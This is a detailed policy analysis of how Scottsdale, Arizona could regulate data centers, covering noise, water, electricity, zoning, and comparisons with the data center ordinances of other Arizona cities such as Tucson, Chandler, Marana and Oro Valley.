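At Aligned's density, a school-sized site of 10 to 15 acres would hold 29 to 43 MW, two or three times as much as the larger of Burke's existing facilities, so land is less of an obstacle than it might seem. But the I-1 height rule would constrain the design. If a square 15-acre plot, about 800 feet across, had houses on every side, the 36-foot limit would apply to all but about one acre in the middle, because the rest would be within 300 feet of the houses.

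Political resistance would be a bigger problem for the developer. Wood told the Phoenix Business Journal that developers have to consider the "political will to approve" data center zoning, as well as land and power. Chandler's council unanimously rejected a $2.5 billion data center in December 2025 after dozens of residents spoke against it. A company seems more likely to look for industrial land where Scottsdale's council has no vote than to fight over a school site.

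The owner of an empty office building would also need the council's help, because the land use table does not allow data processing in the Commercial Office district. The firm Bergin, Frakes, Smalley & Oberholtzer told the city that office vacancies persist across Scottsdale and asked it to amend the table so that owners could convert offices to storage with a use permit. A data center developer could ask for a similar change. The council could refuse that too, or it could agree but still require a use permit and decide each conversion separately.

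## Noise, water and electricity: the harms and the city's power over them

If Scottsdale requires a use permit for data centers, the council will have to choose the permit's conditions. Of the three concerns Solange Whitehead listed, the city has the most power over noise and the least over electricity. Its power over water falls in between, because the city runs its own water utility but gets most of its supply from a river it does not control.

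The three concerns have a common cause in heat. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which a data center has to remove day and night. The operator can evaporate water, or it can blow air across hot coils, which usually takes more electricity and more fans. A rule that reduces one harm can therefore make another worse.

### Why a quiet hum can be a nuisance

Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, identify cooling equipment and backup generators as the two main sources of noise. Cooling equipment, which includes fans, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines), runs continuously. Backup generators are usually louder but run mainly during tests and power failures.

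Engineers measure sound in decibels (dB). An increase of 10 dB sounds about twice as loud to most people. Two identical machines together are 3 dB louder than one, and ten are 10 dB louder. On a chart from the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA (2022), a soft whisper five feet away is 40 dB and conversation at three feet is 60 dB.

Most noise limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which discount low-pitched sound because the ear is less sensitive to it. A 60 dB hum at 120 hertz (vibrations per second), a little more than an octave below middle C, registers as only about 43 dBA. A C-weighted reading, which hardly discounts low pitches, would be nearly 60 dBC.

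Data centers can easily produce hums like that. Transformers in North America hum at about 120 hertz, and a fan's main tone depends on how many blades pass a fixed point each second. A six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute produces a tone of 118 hertz, according to *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, a 2026 review by Harvard researchers Bray and Dominici. Low-pitched sound fades more slowly in air than high-pitched sound, and it bends around barriers and passes through house walls more easily. A steady tone also stands out from the background, so international standards add 3 to 6 dB to the measured level when a tone is clearly audible. A simple dBA limit does not include this adjustment.

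People complain even about sites that meet their noise limits. At a data center in Sterling, Virginia, a county supervisor saw readings of 51 to 53 dBA at a residential property line, where the limit was 55, while residents reported a hum and vibration. That site isn't typical, because it runs its own gas turbines around the clock. Near an Amazon data center in Prince William County, Virginia, new fans cut the noise from roughly 58–65 dBA to 48–55 dBA. Residents put the cost at about $30 million. Later C-weighted averages were 60 to 63 dBC. The gap between the two scales was therefore about 10 dB, well below the 20 dB at which a German standard calls for a closer look at low-frequency noise. Low-frequency noise probably explains some of the complaints there, but not all.

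The evidence of harm from data center noise is weaker than the amount of news coverage suggests. Bray and Dominici found reported levels from 39 to more than 70 dBA, but people had taken those readings at different distances and with different instruments, many of them consumer meters. None came from a peer-reviewed study with properly calibrated equipment. People rarely measure noise at quiet data centers, so the readings are of little use for estimating how common the problem is. Bray and Dominici also found no peer-reviewed study of the health of people living near data centers, and they base their concern about sleep and annoyance on research into other sources of noise.

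### From a generator to a house

In the open, sound from a small source falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, but real sites don't always follow that rule. For *Operational Noise Verification Report*, Danon (2025) used calibrated meters at a Microsoft data center near Sydney, Australia, under contract to the company. He recorded 75 dBA at 1 meter from an enclosed diesel generator running without a load, 57 at 20 meters, 54 at 40 meters and 52 at 60 meters. The level fell by only 3 dB between 20 and 40 meters, probably because the generator is large and nearby surfaces reflect its sound.

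Starting from the measurement at 60 meters, the level at a house farther away would lie somewhere between these two estimates:

| Distance from the generator | If sound falls 6 dB per doubling | If sound falls 3 dB per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m (about 200 feet) | 52 dBA, measured | 52 dBA, measured |
| 120 m (about 400 feet) | 46 dBA | 49 dBA |
| 240 m (about 800 feet) | 40 dBA | 46 dBA |

The slower rate probably overstates the noise at 800 feet, since a generator behaves more like a small source from farther away. One generator at that distance would be close to the World Health Organization's night guideline of 45 dBA for road traffic, although the guideline is a long-term average. Ten running together would be 10 dB louder, at 50 to 56 dBA, and louder still when supplying power in an outage.

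Houses in Scottsdale could be much closer than that. At 50 feet, the minimum distance for outdoor activities in the city's industrial districts, the Sydney generator would produce about 59 dBA, not counting any reduction from a screening wall.

The same report shows that a big data center can be quiet at the nearest homes. The Sydney site has 480 air-handling units and 62 generators. At the nearest homes, the cooling noise was too faint to distinguish from traffic, so Danon calculated it from measurements beside the equipment. He got 30 and 32 dBA at two test points, where the limits are 36 and 50. Microsoft paid for the work, but the method can be checked, and the levels are low mainly because of distance.

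### The hum in Chandler

The best-known noise dispute in the Phoenix area began in Chandler in 2014. *Why Everything Is Getting Louder* (Bosker, 2019) describes how Karthic Thallikar, an engineer, started hearing a steady whine on his evening walks and later in his bedroom. He traced it to chillers at a CyrusOne data center about half a mile away. The campus had substations able to supply 112 MW, so it is a reasonable comparison for the 135 MW project that might fit on Scottsdale's General Dynamics site.

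Thallikar complained for years without success. A council member told him that police had visited the site 16 times and found the noise too slight to be an issue. Other neighbors then began to hear it, and by early 2018 more than 120 people had complained. A petition drew 317 signatures. CyrusOne's own acoustic consultant measured a pure tone between 630 and 1,000 hertz, and the company agreed to spend $2 million wrapping its chillers in vinyl blankets designed to cut the noise by 10 dB.

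When Bosker visited in the summer of 2019, CyrusOne had wrapped 24 of its 56 chillers. Neighbors disagreed about whether the wrapping had helped, and Thallikar thought the noise was about 20% better. Towne (2020) reported in *Land Zo* that the hum still bothered residents the following spring. A city spokesman told Towne that the company had complied with the noise ordinance before, during and after the work.

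Published measurements of the loudness near Chandler's data centers are poor. A city official put background levels there at about 45 to 50 dB, similar to an ordinary urban neighborhood. The pitch is better documented, at 630 to 1,000 hertz. A-weighting discounts sound in that range by no more than 2 dB, so the C-weighted limit usually recommended for low-frequency noise would have made almost no difference in Chandler, though an extra penalty for tones might have. If Scottsdale wants to deal with both kinds of complaint, it needs to address low frequencies and tones separately.

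The noise could also grow, because CyrusOne had room for 96 more chillers in 2019. If all the machines were alike and equally distant from a house, 152 of them would be about 4 dB louder than 56, which would cancel almost half the noise reduction from the blankets. Unlike a standard for each machine, a limit on the whole site's noise, measured at its boundary or at the nearest homes, would cover later additions.

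Chandler's land use history also resembles what Scottsdale could face in its industrial districts. Most of the CyrusOne land had been zoned industrial since 1983, 13 years before the closest homes were built. Planners were not required to consider noise when they issued permits, and they did not consider it. The noise code banned "disturbing or unreasonably loud noise", but a police commander told Bosker that he would not cite anyone for a hum at that level.

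### What Scottsdale can do about noise

The federal government stopped funding its noise control office in the early 1980s, leaving noise regulation mostly to states and local governments. A city can limit sound levels, restrict when generators are tested, require distance from homes, and require sound measurements before and after construction. Other Arizona cities already use some of these powers, but Scottsdale's industrial zoning has no decibel limit.

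A numerical limit would also fit Arizona's new law on administrative approval better than a ban on "disturbing" noise, because staff can check a site plan and an acoustic study against a number but can't easily judge whether a planned building will disturb someone.

Kyle Hart of the National Parks Conservation Association told EESI, an environmental policy institute, that low-frequency noise is difficult to measure with a decibel meter, which makes local limits hard to enforce. One answer is to make the operator pay for better measurements. In Sydney, the government of New South Wales required Microsoft to submit a report from an independent, officially endorsed consultant within three months of opening. Bray and Dominici recommend at least 72 hours of continuous monitoring, with C-weighted levels and a detailed breakdown by pitch.

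Developers may not object to clear noise limits. Gregory Miller, an acoustic consultant whose clients include data center developers, said that a lack of reliable noise codes was one of his firm's greatest challenges, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *Helping Noisy Data Centers Fit Into Residential Neighborhoods* (2025). With a clear limit, engineers know what to design for, and choosing quieter equipment at the start is usually easier than adding it later.

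### How much water a data center would use

Evaporative cooling removes heat by letting some of the water in a cooling tower evaporate, and the operator has to replace the lost water. An air-cooled chiller releases heat through coils and fans and uses very little water.

The estimates below show what that choice could mean in Scottsdale. They use water rates that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid adapted from a 2025 study by Lei and colleagues, excluding water used at power plants. The rates are modeled rather than measured, and a data center in the Arizona desert could use more. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.

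| Type of cooling | Liters per kilowatt-hour | 15 MW, acre-feet a year | 135 MW, acre-feet a year | 200 MW, acre-feet a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chiller with evaporation | 1.90 | 200 | 1,820 | 2,700 |
| Liquid-cooled computers with a dry cooler, helped by some evaporation | 0.14 | 15 | 134 | 199 |
| Air-cooled chiller | 0.03 | 3 | 29 | 43 |

Scottsdale delivers very roughly 75,000 acre-feet of water a year. A 135 MW data center with evaporative cooling would add between 2% and 3% to that total, and a 200 MW one between 3% and 4%. With air-cooled chillers, either one would add less than 0.1%. The type of cooling affects water use far more than the size of the facility does. An evaporative 15 MW facility would use several times as much water as an air-cooled 200 MW one.

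In July, Mayor Lisa Borowsky put the threshold for a large water user at 250,000 gallons a year. Even an air-cooled 15 MW data center would use about four times that much, so an ordinance based on her figure would cover practically any data center.

Scottsdale's water supply is under pressure. Most of its drinking water comes from the Colorado River through the Central Arizona Project, a canal that has low priority when the river runs short. Federal officials declared a shortage for every year from 2022 to 2026. The shortage rules in place since 2007 expire at the end of 2026, so the city has to plan for new customers while the terms of its largest supply are changing. An extra 1,820 acre-feet of steady demand would be harder to meet in a year of deep cuts than the small percentages suggest.

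Scottsdale can treat and reuse much of the water that households use indoors, because it goes down a drain, but the city can't recover water that evaporates from a cooling tower. Some companies also rely heavily on drinking water. By Google's figures, about 78% of the 7.7 billion gallons in its reported total was potable.

### What "closed cooling" leaves out

The closed cooling system that Borowsky wants, which the industry often offers, can save a great deal of water, but a system described as closed can still be part of a data center that consumes water. If the recycled water releases its heat through an evaporative tower, the tower consumes water. In the figures from Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, liquid-cooled computers connected to a water-cooled chiller use about 1.75 liters per kilowatt-hour, more than 12 times as much as the version with a dry cooler. A closed-loop requirement would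 therefore be easier to meet without saving water than a limit on annual water use.

Air cooling saves water but generally uses more electricity, and an air-cooled chiller draws the most power on hot afternoons, when demand from Arizona's homes is also highest. Air cooling can also be noisier. The City of Chandler attributed an increase in potential noise partly to the industry's move from water-cooled to electrically cooled facilities. If a council required very low water use without limiting noise, it could end up with a large array of fans near homes.

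Newer equipment may ease the conflict. Piping cooling liquid directly to the chips can reduce or eliminate the fans inside the servers. Vendors and the trade press say this lowers noise in the computer halls from about 85 to 95 dBA to 65 to 75 dBA. These company figures cover the noise workers hear indoors, not what neighbors hear, and most designs still need some fans outside. Bray and Dominici estimate that the noisiest and quietest cooling equipment differ by 15 to 30 dB, but nobody has confirmed such a difference between whole data centers.

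Generating electricity from natural gas uses another 1.17 liters of water per kilowatt-hour by the same estimates, or about 1,120 acre-feet a year for a 135 MW data center. That is nearly 40 times what an air-cooled facility of that size would use on its own site, though most of it would probably come from outside Scottsdale. Air cooling still uses less water overall. With power from gas, an air-cooled data center would consume more water in total than an evaporative one only if it used more than two and a half times as much electricity.

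Scottsdale has power over the water it delivers and can set general terms for large customers, though the attorney's reported advice about Axon suggests that it can't easily impose special terms on one applicant. The state regulates groundwater pumping in the Phoenix area, and the federal government manages the river. The city has no authority over cooling water at a power plant elsewhere.

### What 15 and 200 MW mean over a year

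A data center that draws 15 MW continuously uses about 131 gigawatt-hours a year (15 MW multiplied by 8,760 hours), and one that draws 200 MW uses 1,752 gigawatt-hours. An average Arizona home uses roughly 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so the smaller data center would use as much electricity as about 10,000 homes and the larger as much as about 135,000. Actual use would be somewhat lower because data centers do not run at full capacity all the time, although those built for AI come close.

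A utility must have enough plants and lines to meet demand at the busiest hour, so that peak matters more to the grid than annual totals. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite an AI campus in Indiana associated with a rise in peak demand from 2,800 MW to more than 7,000 MW. They also note that a data center can be ready in one or two years, while transmission lines take longer. A campus as large as the one in Indiana would not fit in Scottsdale, but the mismatch in timing applies to smaller projects too.

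### Who decides what a data center pays for power

Two utilities supply Scottsdale's electricity, each in its own part of the city. Arizona Public Service (APS) is an investor-owned company, and the Arizona Corporation Commission, which has five elected members, must approve its rates. Salt River Project (SRP) is a public power and water provider whose own elected board sets its prices. A data center's electricity bill could therefore depend on which utility serves its site, and Scottsdale's council has no vote on either utility's rates.

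Other customers mainly worry that they will pay for equipment built to serve a data center. If a utility builds a power plant for a 200 MW customer that later leaves or uses only half the power it requested, somebody still has to cover the cost. Regulators can reduce that risk with separate rates for very large users, long contracts, deposits or minimum bills that apply even when a customer uses less power than planned.

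In June 2025, APS asked the Arizona Corporation Commission for a general rate increase, with a steeper rise for very large customers such as data centers. In December 2025, the commission approved a contract for Tucson Electric Power to supply a data center called Project Blue. The project shows how limited a city's influence can be, since Tucson's council refused to annex the site but could not stop the utility from agreeing to serve it.

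Utilities and developers often reply that a large, steady customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. That can happen when a utility has spare capacity, or when the new customer pays more than it costs to serve. It is less likely when the utility must build expensive plants and lines first. Whether bills fall depends on the contract and the rates, which a zoning hearing is badly suited to examine.

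The industry's other common argument is tax revenue. A large data center can bring in construction and property taxes while adding few children to schools or cars to roads. But total investment is a poor guide to what a city would collect. Much of that money goes to computers, and Bosker reported that Arizona had given generous tax incentives to companies that put their servers in the state, after lobbying by CyrusOne. Job estimates can also be much larger than the number of people who work in the building, because the usual economic models include jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending.

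### Proof of supply and on-site power

Scottsdale can still ask a developer to show where its electricity will come from. Proof of supply would help the city avoid approving a building that stands unfinished for years waiting for a connection. It would not show who was paying for the new substation or lower anyone's bill. To address those costs, Scottsdale could take part in APS rate cases or comment to SRP's board, as other interested parties do.

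A requirement for proof could also push a developer toward generating power on its own land. Miller, the acoustic consultant, said that on-site power plants are often at least as noisy as the data centers they serve. In measurements collected by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, one 100 MW gas turbine produced 100 dBA at 120 meters from an air intake with no silencer. Silencers would lower that considerably, but the city would still want to know about on-site power before approving a site plan. A plant of 100 MW or more would also need a certificate from the Corporation Commission. The city's own zoning and noise rules would matter more for a smaller plant.

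## Rules other Arizona cities have adopted

No report of the November discussion names a specific rule that Scottsdale is considering. Borowsky asked what other communities rely on, so the attorney will probably look first at other Arizona cities. Several of them have written data center rules since 2022. Goodyear, a suburb west of Phoenix, compared the cities' rules in a handout, *Data Center Regulation Comparisons* (2026), while working on its own rules. The handout lists Scottsdale, Glendale and Peoria as cities without a separate data center ordinance.

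### Which buildings count as data centers

Tucson's council voted 6-1 to adopt its rules on August 5, 2026, according to the City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026). The draft the council received that day, the City of Tucson's *Draft Redline Code Amendment Large-Scale Data Centers*, covers any data center with more than 25,000 square feet of floor space or that uses more than 20 MW.

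Burke puts Scottsdale's existing data centers at 5 to 15 MW, but both would probably count as large in Tucson, where the floor space limit is 25,000 square feet. At the density of EdgeCore's campus in Mesa, 5 MW takes about 34,000 square feet and 15 MW about 103,000. Buildings from around 2000 probably need even more room per megawatt. To reach Tucson's 20 MW limit in less than 25,000 square feet, a data center would have to be more than five times as dense as EdgeCore's. For now, floor space determines whether nearly any data center counts as large in Tucson, and the 20 MW limit matters mainly if denser ones are built.

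In March 2026, Tucson's staff first proposed a looser definition, with a threshold of 50,000 square feet, so that the strict rules would not reach smaller facilities "which generate minimal community impact" (City of Tucson, *Data Centers FAQ*, 2026). That version might have exempted a 5 MW building, at the smaller end of Burke's range.

Mesa's *Ordinance No. 5957*, which the city council passed in July 2025, defines a data center as a facility, or part of one, "whose principal use" is to house computer systems for storing and processing data. It sets no size threshold. Scottsdale's two facilities would count if that is their main business. A server room that supports a factory would not make the factory a data center, because Mesa treats the servers as an ancillary use, meaning one that serves the main use of the site.

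Developers can get around a size threshold, for example by building at 19 MW and expanding later, or by dividing one project among neighboring parcels with different owners on paper. An April 2026 draft in Tucson would have allowed the second approach because it counted facilities together only if they had "the same controlling ownership interest", according to the City of Tucson's *Large Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026). The August text drops those words and counts everything on a contiguous site. Oro Valley's planning commission wanted to add up the power used across interconnected parcels and buildings, which would also help with campuses divided by a street.

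Tucson's power threshold is also ambiguous. The text refers to a facility that "uses greater than 20 megawatts (MW) of energy", but megawatts measure the rate of use, and the text doesn't specify peak or average use. The operator of a data center that peaks at 24 MW and averages 18 MW could argue that it falls below the threshold, if its floor space were also small enough. Scottsdale could avoid that dispute by using the maximum demand in the utility's service agreement.

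The exemption for ancillary uses can be a loophole too, and its limits vary by city. The City of Chandler's *Ordinance No. 5033* (December 2022) limits an ancillary data center to 10% of the building's footprint. The data center must serve the property owner's own business, and it can't rent capacity to others or occupy a separate building. A hospital in Chandler would need special approval for even a small separate server building. The Town of Marana's *Marana Ordinance No. 2024.029* (2024) instead allows up to 15% of the site. On a 47-acre site, that is 7 acres, enough for about 20 MW at the density of Aligned's Glendale campus. A large company could run a data center bigger than either of Scottsdale's and still call it ancillary, as long as it used the computers itself.

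### How a developer gets permission

Phoenix, Mesa, Tucson and Chandler all require a council vote for a new data center, but they differ in where a developer may apply to build one and what kind of approval the developer needs.

Phoenix regulates data centers through a type of use permit it calls a special permit, which adds a use to the land without changing its existing zoning. The City of Phoenix's *Zoning Ordinance Text Amendment Z-TA-2-25-Y* (2025), a staff proposal from May, listed five districts where the council could grant the permit, including two commercial districts. The council unanimously adopted a modified version in July. According to the City of Phoenix, planning director Josh Bednarek said the city was "not banning data centers" and described a process in which developers talk to staff earlier about location and safety.

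Mesa requires a planned area development (PAD) for data centers, a type of zoning tailored to a single project. Developers can seek a PAD only in the General Industrial and Heavy Industrial districts, and the city council must specifically authorize the data center when it approves the plan. Mesa does not allow standalone data centers in its light industrial district or business parks.

Mesa's earlier situation closely resembles Scottsdale's. In March 2023, Mesa's zoning administrator classified data centers as a kind of "indoor warehousing and storage". The 2025 ordinance ended that interpretation and changed the definition of warehousing to exclude data centers. Scottsdale would need to make a similar change to its row for "data processing, hosting and related service". If the council added a new entry for data centers but left the old row unchanged, an applicant could argue that the old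 row still allowed them by right.

In Tucson, a large data center needs a PAD or a planned community development, a similar type of zoning. The applicant meets the neighbors, a zoning examiner holds a hearing, and the mayor and council decide. The city has to notify everyone within half a mile and all neighborhood associations within two miles. AZBEX reported that power plants go through the same process. Tucson's planning commission sent the rules to the council without a recommendation because the 6-2 vote in favor fell one short of the seven needed. The two members who voted no thought the measure over-regulated the industry. Several residents told the council to ban large data centers.

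Chandler has required a Planned Area Development (PAD) for data centers since 2022. The developer must hold two neighborhood meetings and send someone with authority over the design. Sending such a person is sensible because residents had complained for years about a hum to people who couldn't change the equipment.

A PAD is a rezoning, so opponents in Scottsdale could petition for a referendum on it, as they did with Axon's. Either approach would keep a public hearing despite the 2025 state law on administrative approval.

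### How two councils used their discretion

In December 2025, Chandler's council turned down a data center proposed for about 40 acres, close to the size of the General Dynamics site. The land already had a PAD for an aerospace engineering and testing facility, so the developer needed the council to replace it. The City of Chandler's *Ordinance No. 5143* (2025) would have done so. The plan was for a data center of about 423,000 square feet, 85 feet high, along with other business space.

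Chandler's planning staff recommended denying a proposed AI data center, according to an October agenda from the City of Chandler (2025), but the planning commission voted 5-1 for approval. Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator who spoke for the developer, told the commission that Chandler could still shape such projects but would lose that power once federal rules overrode local ones. The city council unanimously rejected the project on December 11, and the audience cheered, Fox Business reported in *Arizona city unanimously rejects AI data center after residents' outcry* (2025).

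Glendale residents also objected to Project Eagle, but the council approved it, including its gas-fired power facility, in October 2026. Glendale had no data center ordinance as of June, according to the Goodyear handout. The council could still vote on the project because the developer wanted the city to annex and rezone the land.

Glendale may have had less freedom to refuse than Chandler. Project Baccara, part of the same annexation, had been seeking approval from Maricopa County, whose planning commission backed it in April 2026. The county allows data centers in two industrial districts once it approves a development plan, and it has no special standards for their noise or water use. A city that refuses to annex such a site may get the same data center next door under weaker rules. Chandler's site was already inside the city, so the council's refusal was more likely to stop the project.

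Requiring a council vote doesn't determine whether a project will be approved. It gives residents a hearing and the council a chance to bargain, but a future Scottsdale council could approve a project that the present one would oppose. Fixed standards are harder to bargain away, although some ordinances let the council waive them. Marana's allows this if the applicant explains why it can't comply.

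### Distance and height

The cities' minimum distances from homes vary greatly:

| City | Minimum distance | From what to what |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix (2025 proposal) | 150 feet | Mechanical equipment to residential land or a street |
| Mesa | 400 feet | Data center to residential land |
| Marana | 400 feet | Buildings and equipment to residential land |
| Tempe | 500 feet | Data center to a residential use or district |
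| Gilbert (2026 draft) | 650 feet | Buildings and equipment to residential land |
| Tucson | 2,640 feet | The whole site to homes, most residential zones and schools |

In Scottsdale's industrial districts, outdoor activities can be as close as 50 feet to a residential district. Moving a machine from 50 to 400 feet away would make it 9 to 18 dB quieter at the nearest house, based on the two rates at which sound faded with distance in the Sydney measurements.

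A setback inside the site also favors large parcels. Gilbert, a suburb southeast of Phoenix, has been considering a rule that would require all buildings and equipment to be at least 400 feet from every property line (DiSanto, 2026, *Z26-01 LDC Text Amendment*). A square site would need nearly 15 acres before any of it was buildable, and a square 47-acre site would have about 9 buildable acres. Although the rule doesn't mention schools, it would rule out a data center on most school sites.

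Tucson's half-mile separation from homes and schools is different because it is measured from the site, so a developer can't meet it by rearranging the buildings. A square 47-acre site would have to sit in an area of about 1.4 square miles, including the site, with no homes or schools. Tucson also requires 1,000 feet between the site and any commercial or office zone. In Scottsdale, the 1,000-foot rule alone would probably exclude new data centers from most of the business district around the airport, where city staff say the existing ones have caused no trouble.

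Height limits matter less because Scottsdale already has them. Tucson caps height at 50 feet and Gilbert's draft would cap it at 55, while Scottsdale allows up to 52 feet in one industrial district and 30 in the other. But the council can agree to other heights in a PAD, and the developer in Chandler asked for 85 feet.

### Noise limits and who measures them

Chandler requires a data center to be no louder than its surroundings were before it was built. An independent acoustic engineer first measures the background noise, including at the nearest residential property line. The operator must then commission a noise study when the building opens and once a year for five years. Because the limit is based on existing noise, it is stricter in quieter neighborhoods.

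A data center that complies can still raise the total noise level by up to 3 dB. A second data center would get a higher limit if its developer measured the background noise after the first one opened. A developer could also get a higher limit by measuring at the noisiest time of day.

Phoenix's staff first proposed a similar rule for sites within 300 feet of homes. Their draft would have let a data center exceed the existing noise level by 5%, which is ambiguous because decibels are logarithmic. Five percent of a 50 dB reading is 2.5 dB, or almost 80% more sound energy. If the 5% referred to sound energy, the allowance was 0.2 dB, which is too small to measure reliably outdoors. The council replaced the percentage with fixed limits of 55 dB from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 45 dB at night, according to AZBEX.

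Marana's 2024 ordinance limited data center noise near homes to 55 dBA, day and night. On October 20, 2026, the town council lowered the nighttime limit to 50 dBA, as Tucson Daily Brief reported in *Marana tightens data center noise rules and adds decommissioning bonds* (2026). The council also added C-weighted limits for low-pitched rumble and a 5 dB penalty for audible tones. A steady whine like Chandler's that measures 46 dBA at night would now count as 51 dBA and exceed the limit.

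Marana also made background measurements harder to manipulate. Developers must measure for 24 hours, and the quietest hourly average becomes the baseline.

Councilman Patrick Cavanaugh cast the only vote against Marana's changes because he doubted that the town could enforce them against operators who might treat fines as a business expense. Mesa's fines are low enough to make that a plausible concern. A first violation carries a fine of $150 to $1,500, and repeat violations carry fines of up to $2,500. Each day counts as a separate violation, but a year of maximum daily fines would total about $900,000, less than half of what CyrusOne agreed to spend on quieting its chillers in Chandler. However, after three violations in 24 months, Mesa treats another as a crime punishable by up to six months in jail.

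Withholding permission to open the building is a stronger measure. Marana won't issue a permanent certificate of occupancy until a noise study shows that the site complies. Until then, the operator gets temporary certificates of 30 days at a time, which gives it a financial reason to fix any noise problem. Once the site has its permanent certificate, the town has to rely on fines, action against the business license and the courts. Scottsdale could use the same approach, but the noise study should test the equipment at peak load, as Marana and Chandler require, because a half-empty data center may pass easily.

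### Water rules

Marana doesn't supply drinking water to cool data centers, so developers have to find another source. Tucson bans the use of drinking water for cooling unless the facility is big enough to come under a separate ordinance for large water users. Phoenix passed its own ordinance for large water users in 2024, before it wrote its zoning rules for data centers.

These rules control where the water comes from more than how much a data center uses. A developer could switch to treated wastewater and still evaporate all of it, though a desert city may have other uses for that water. Gilbert's draft would also restrict equipment by banning open-loop evaporative cooling. That would save more water, but people could dispute what "open-loop" means, just as they could with "closed". Scottsdale could check an annual limit more easily by reading the water meter.

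### Proof of power and the use of generators

Phoenix's May 2025 draft required a letter from a utility confirming that it could supply the project with power within two years. The adopted rules still require power assurances. Marana asks for documentation from the utility and an assessment of future energy needs. Tucson asks for certification that enough energy is available and a description of the energy sources, including renewables.

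Gilbert's draft would require developers to get "complete approval" from the Arizona Corporation Commission before applying to the town. It is unclear how this would apply to a data center without its own power plant. The commission regulates utilities and large power facilities rather than ordinary commercial buildings, so the developer might have no approval to request.

Tucson also requires data centers to be able to disconnect from the grid when the utility asks. Backup energy must come from both generators and batteries, with storage for two hours of typical operation. A data center that typically draws 135 megawatts would need 270 megawatt-hours of storage.

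Tucson lets data center operators run their generators at the utility's request, which can help the grid on a hot afternoon. Marana, by contrast, lets a generator exceed the noise limits only during a "genuine and unforeseen" loss of power, and voluntary agreements to cut demand don't qualify. Scottsdale would have to decide whether regional reliability justifies more noise for neighbors.

### Abandoned sites and outdated rules

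Marana's October changes also require developers to guarantee the cost of dismantling a data center. Before the town issues any permits, developers must post a bond, letter of credit or similar security covering that cost plus 15% for contingencies. If the whole site stops operating for 12 months in a row, removal must begin within 180 days and finish within another year. The guarantee passes to new owners, including a lender that takes over the property.

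When the mayor asked, staff acknowledged that an operator could meet the requirement by keeping one building running while leaving the others idle. Scottsdale could apply the requirement to each building instead, although that would burden an operator that was only between tenants.

Town manager Terry Rozema said Marana was the only place in Arizona to adopt a data center ordinance before anyone had applied. That makes it the best test of Borowsky's argument for acting early, and the result is mixed. The rules were ready when developers arrived, and the council approved two hyperscale projects in January 2026. But those approvals included the original noise table, so both projects are still held to a nighttime limit of 55 dBA, even though the town now considers 50 appropriate. Cavanaugh said he regretted supporting the two projects.

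Peoria's rules were about 20 years old when its leaders agreed in September 2026 to update them because of rising demand, Santa Cruz reported. Goodyear's handout lists Peoria as having no separate ordinance, so the old rules are presumably part of the general zoning code. Tucson's staff must report back within a year of adoption, which seems a better interval while data centers are changing so fast.

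### Oro Valley's ban

Oro Valley is the closest match to Scottsdale, because it had no application for a hyperscale data center and staff didn't expect one. Staff still thought the town had room, and compared its vacant land and redevelopment sites with a campus of just 38 acres in Phoenix's Ahwatukee area. The campus's developer, Menlo Digital, says it can supply more than 250 MW there, according to Tucson Daily Brief. At that density, a 47-acre site would hold over 300 MW, more than twice the 135 MW estimated for the General Dynamics site.

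The town council started amending its code because the code would have forced staff to approve any data center that complied with it. On October 27, 2026, the planning commission voted 4-1 for a version that would have banned data centers of 20 MW or more unless they got a PAD. Smaller ones would have needed a use permit and had to report their energy and water use every year. They would also have had to stay 250 feet from residential areas and 500 feet from schools and parks, the same distances the town uses for drive-throughs.

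A staff member said the threshold was "purely by judgment" and that there was "no magic to that number". Commissioner William Thomas thought 10 MW would suit the town better. Sandra Wilson, who cast the only no vote, wondered why the town should allow any data centers, since they employ few people and bring in little or no sales tax. Chair Anna Clark called a complete ban "a very, very bad idea" because local companies may need more computing capacity than a server closet provides and could move elsewhere to get it.

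Staff estimated that a data center uses 72,000 gallons of water a day for each megawatt, which is probably too high. It is about six times the modeled rate for evaporative cooling that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid give, and hundreds of times their rate for air cooling. The town's water director said a user that needed 2 million gallons a day would be a lot for a system that delivers 4 to 5 million in winter. A 28 MW data center would need that much by the staff estimate, but at the modeled evaporative rate, only a data center of about 166 MW would. The concern about water is reasonable for a very large facility, but it gives little support to a cutoff at 20 MW.

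The next evening the council voted 7-0 to prohibit standalone data centers of every size in the town's zoning districts. Ancillary data centers remain legal, so an employer can keep its own servers. Mayor Joseph Winfield described the ban as the first of two steps, the second being a more thorough study. He cited the town's limited employment land, its water and the possible strain on its electricity supply. Tucson Daily Brief reported that the motion left future councils free to study the subject and adopt a use permit or some other process.

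Both people who spoke at the hearing wanted the council to go further than the commission. One of them, incoming council member Rosa Dailey, pointed out that Oro Valley has no property tax, so the town would get only temporary sales tax from construction and a 4% utility tax.

This approach would let Scottsdale's council end by-right approval of data centers quickly and take more time over noise limits and water rules. But a ban on all standalone data centers would also cover buildings like the two near the airport, and the city has no evidence that those do any harm. If the concern is size, a temporary rule with a size threshold would be more suitable. A ban also removes existing rights from owners of industrial land, which creates a legal risk that Tucson's council chose to avoid.

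### Why a city can't simply stop issuing permits

A moratorium, a temporary halt to construction or permits, is another way to gain time, but Arizona law makes it difficult. The Arizona Legislature's *11-833. Standards for enactment of moratorium; land development; limitations; definitions* covers counties. A county must publish notice at least 30 days before a final public hearing, make written findings that justify the halt, and hold the hearing. For urban land, it can justify a moratorium by showing that one is needed to prevent a shortage of essential public facilities.

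Cities have their own statute, section 9-463.06, with the same heading in Justia's index of state law, and its conditions are probably much the same. Scottsdale would find them hard to meet, because with no applications it could hardly show that data centers were about to cause a shortage, and noise isn't a shortage of public facilities.

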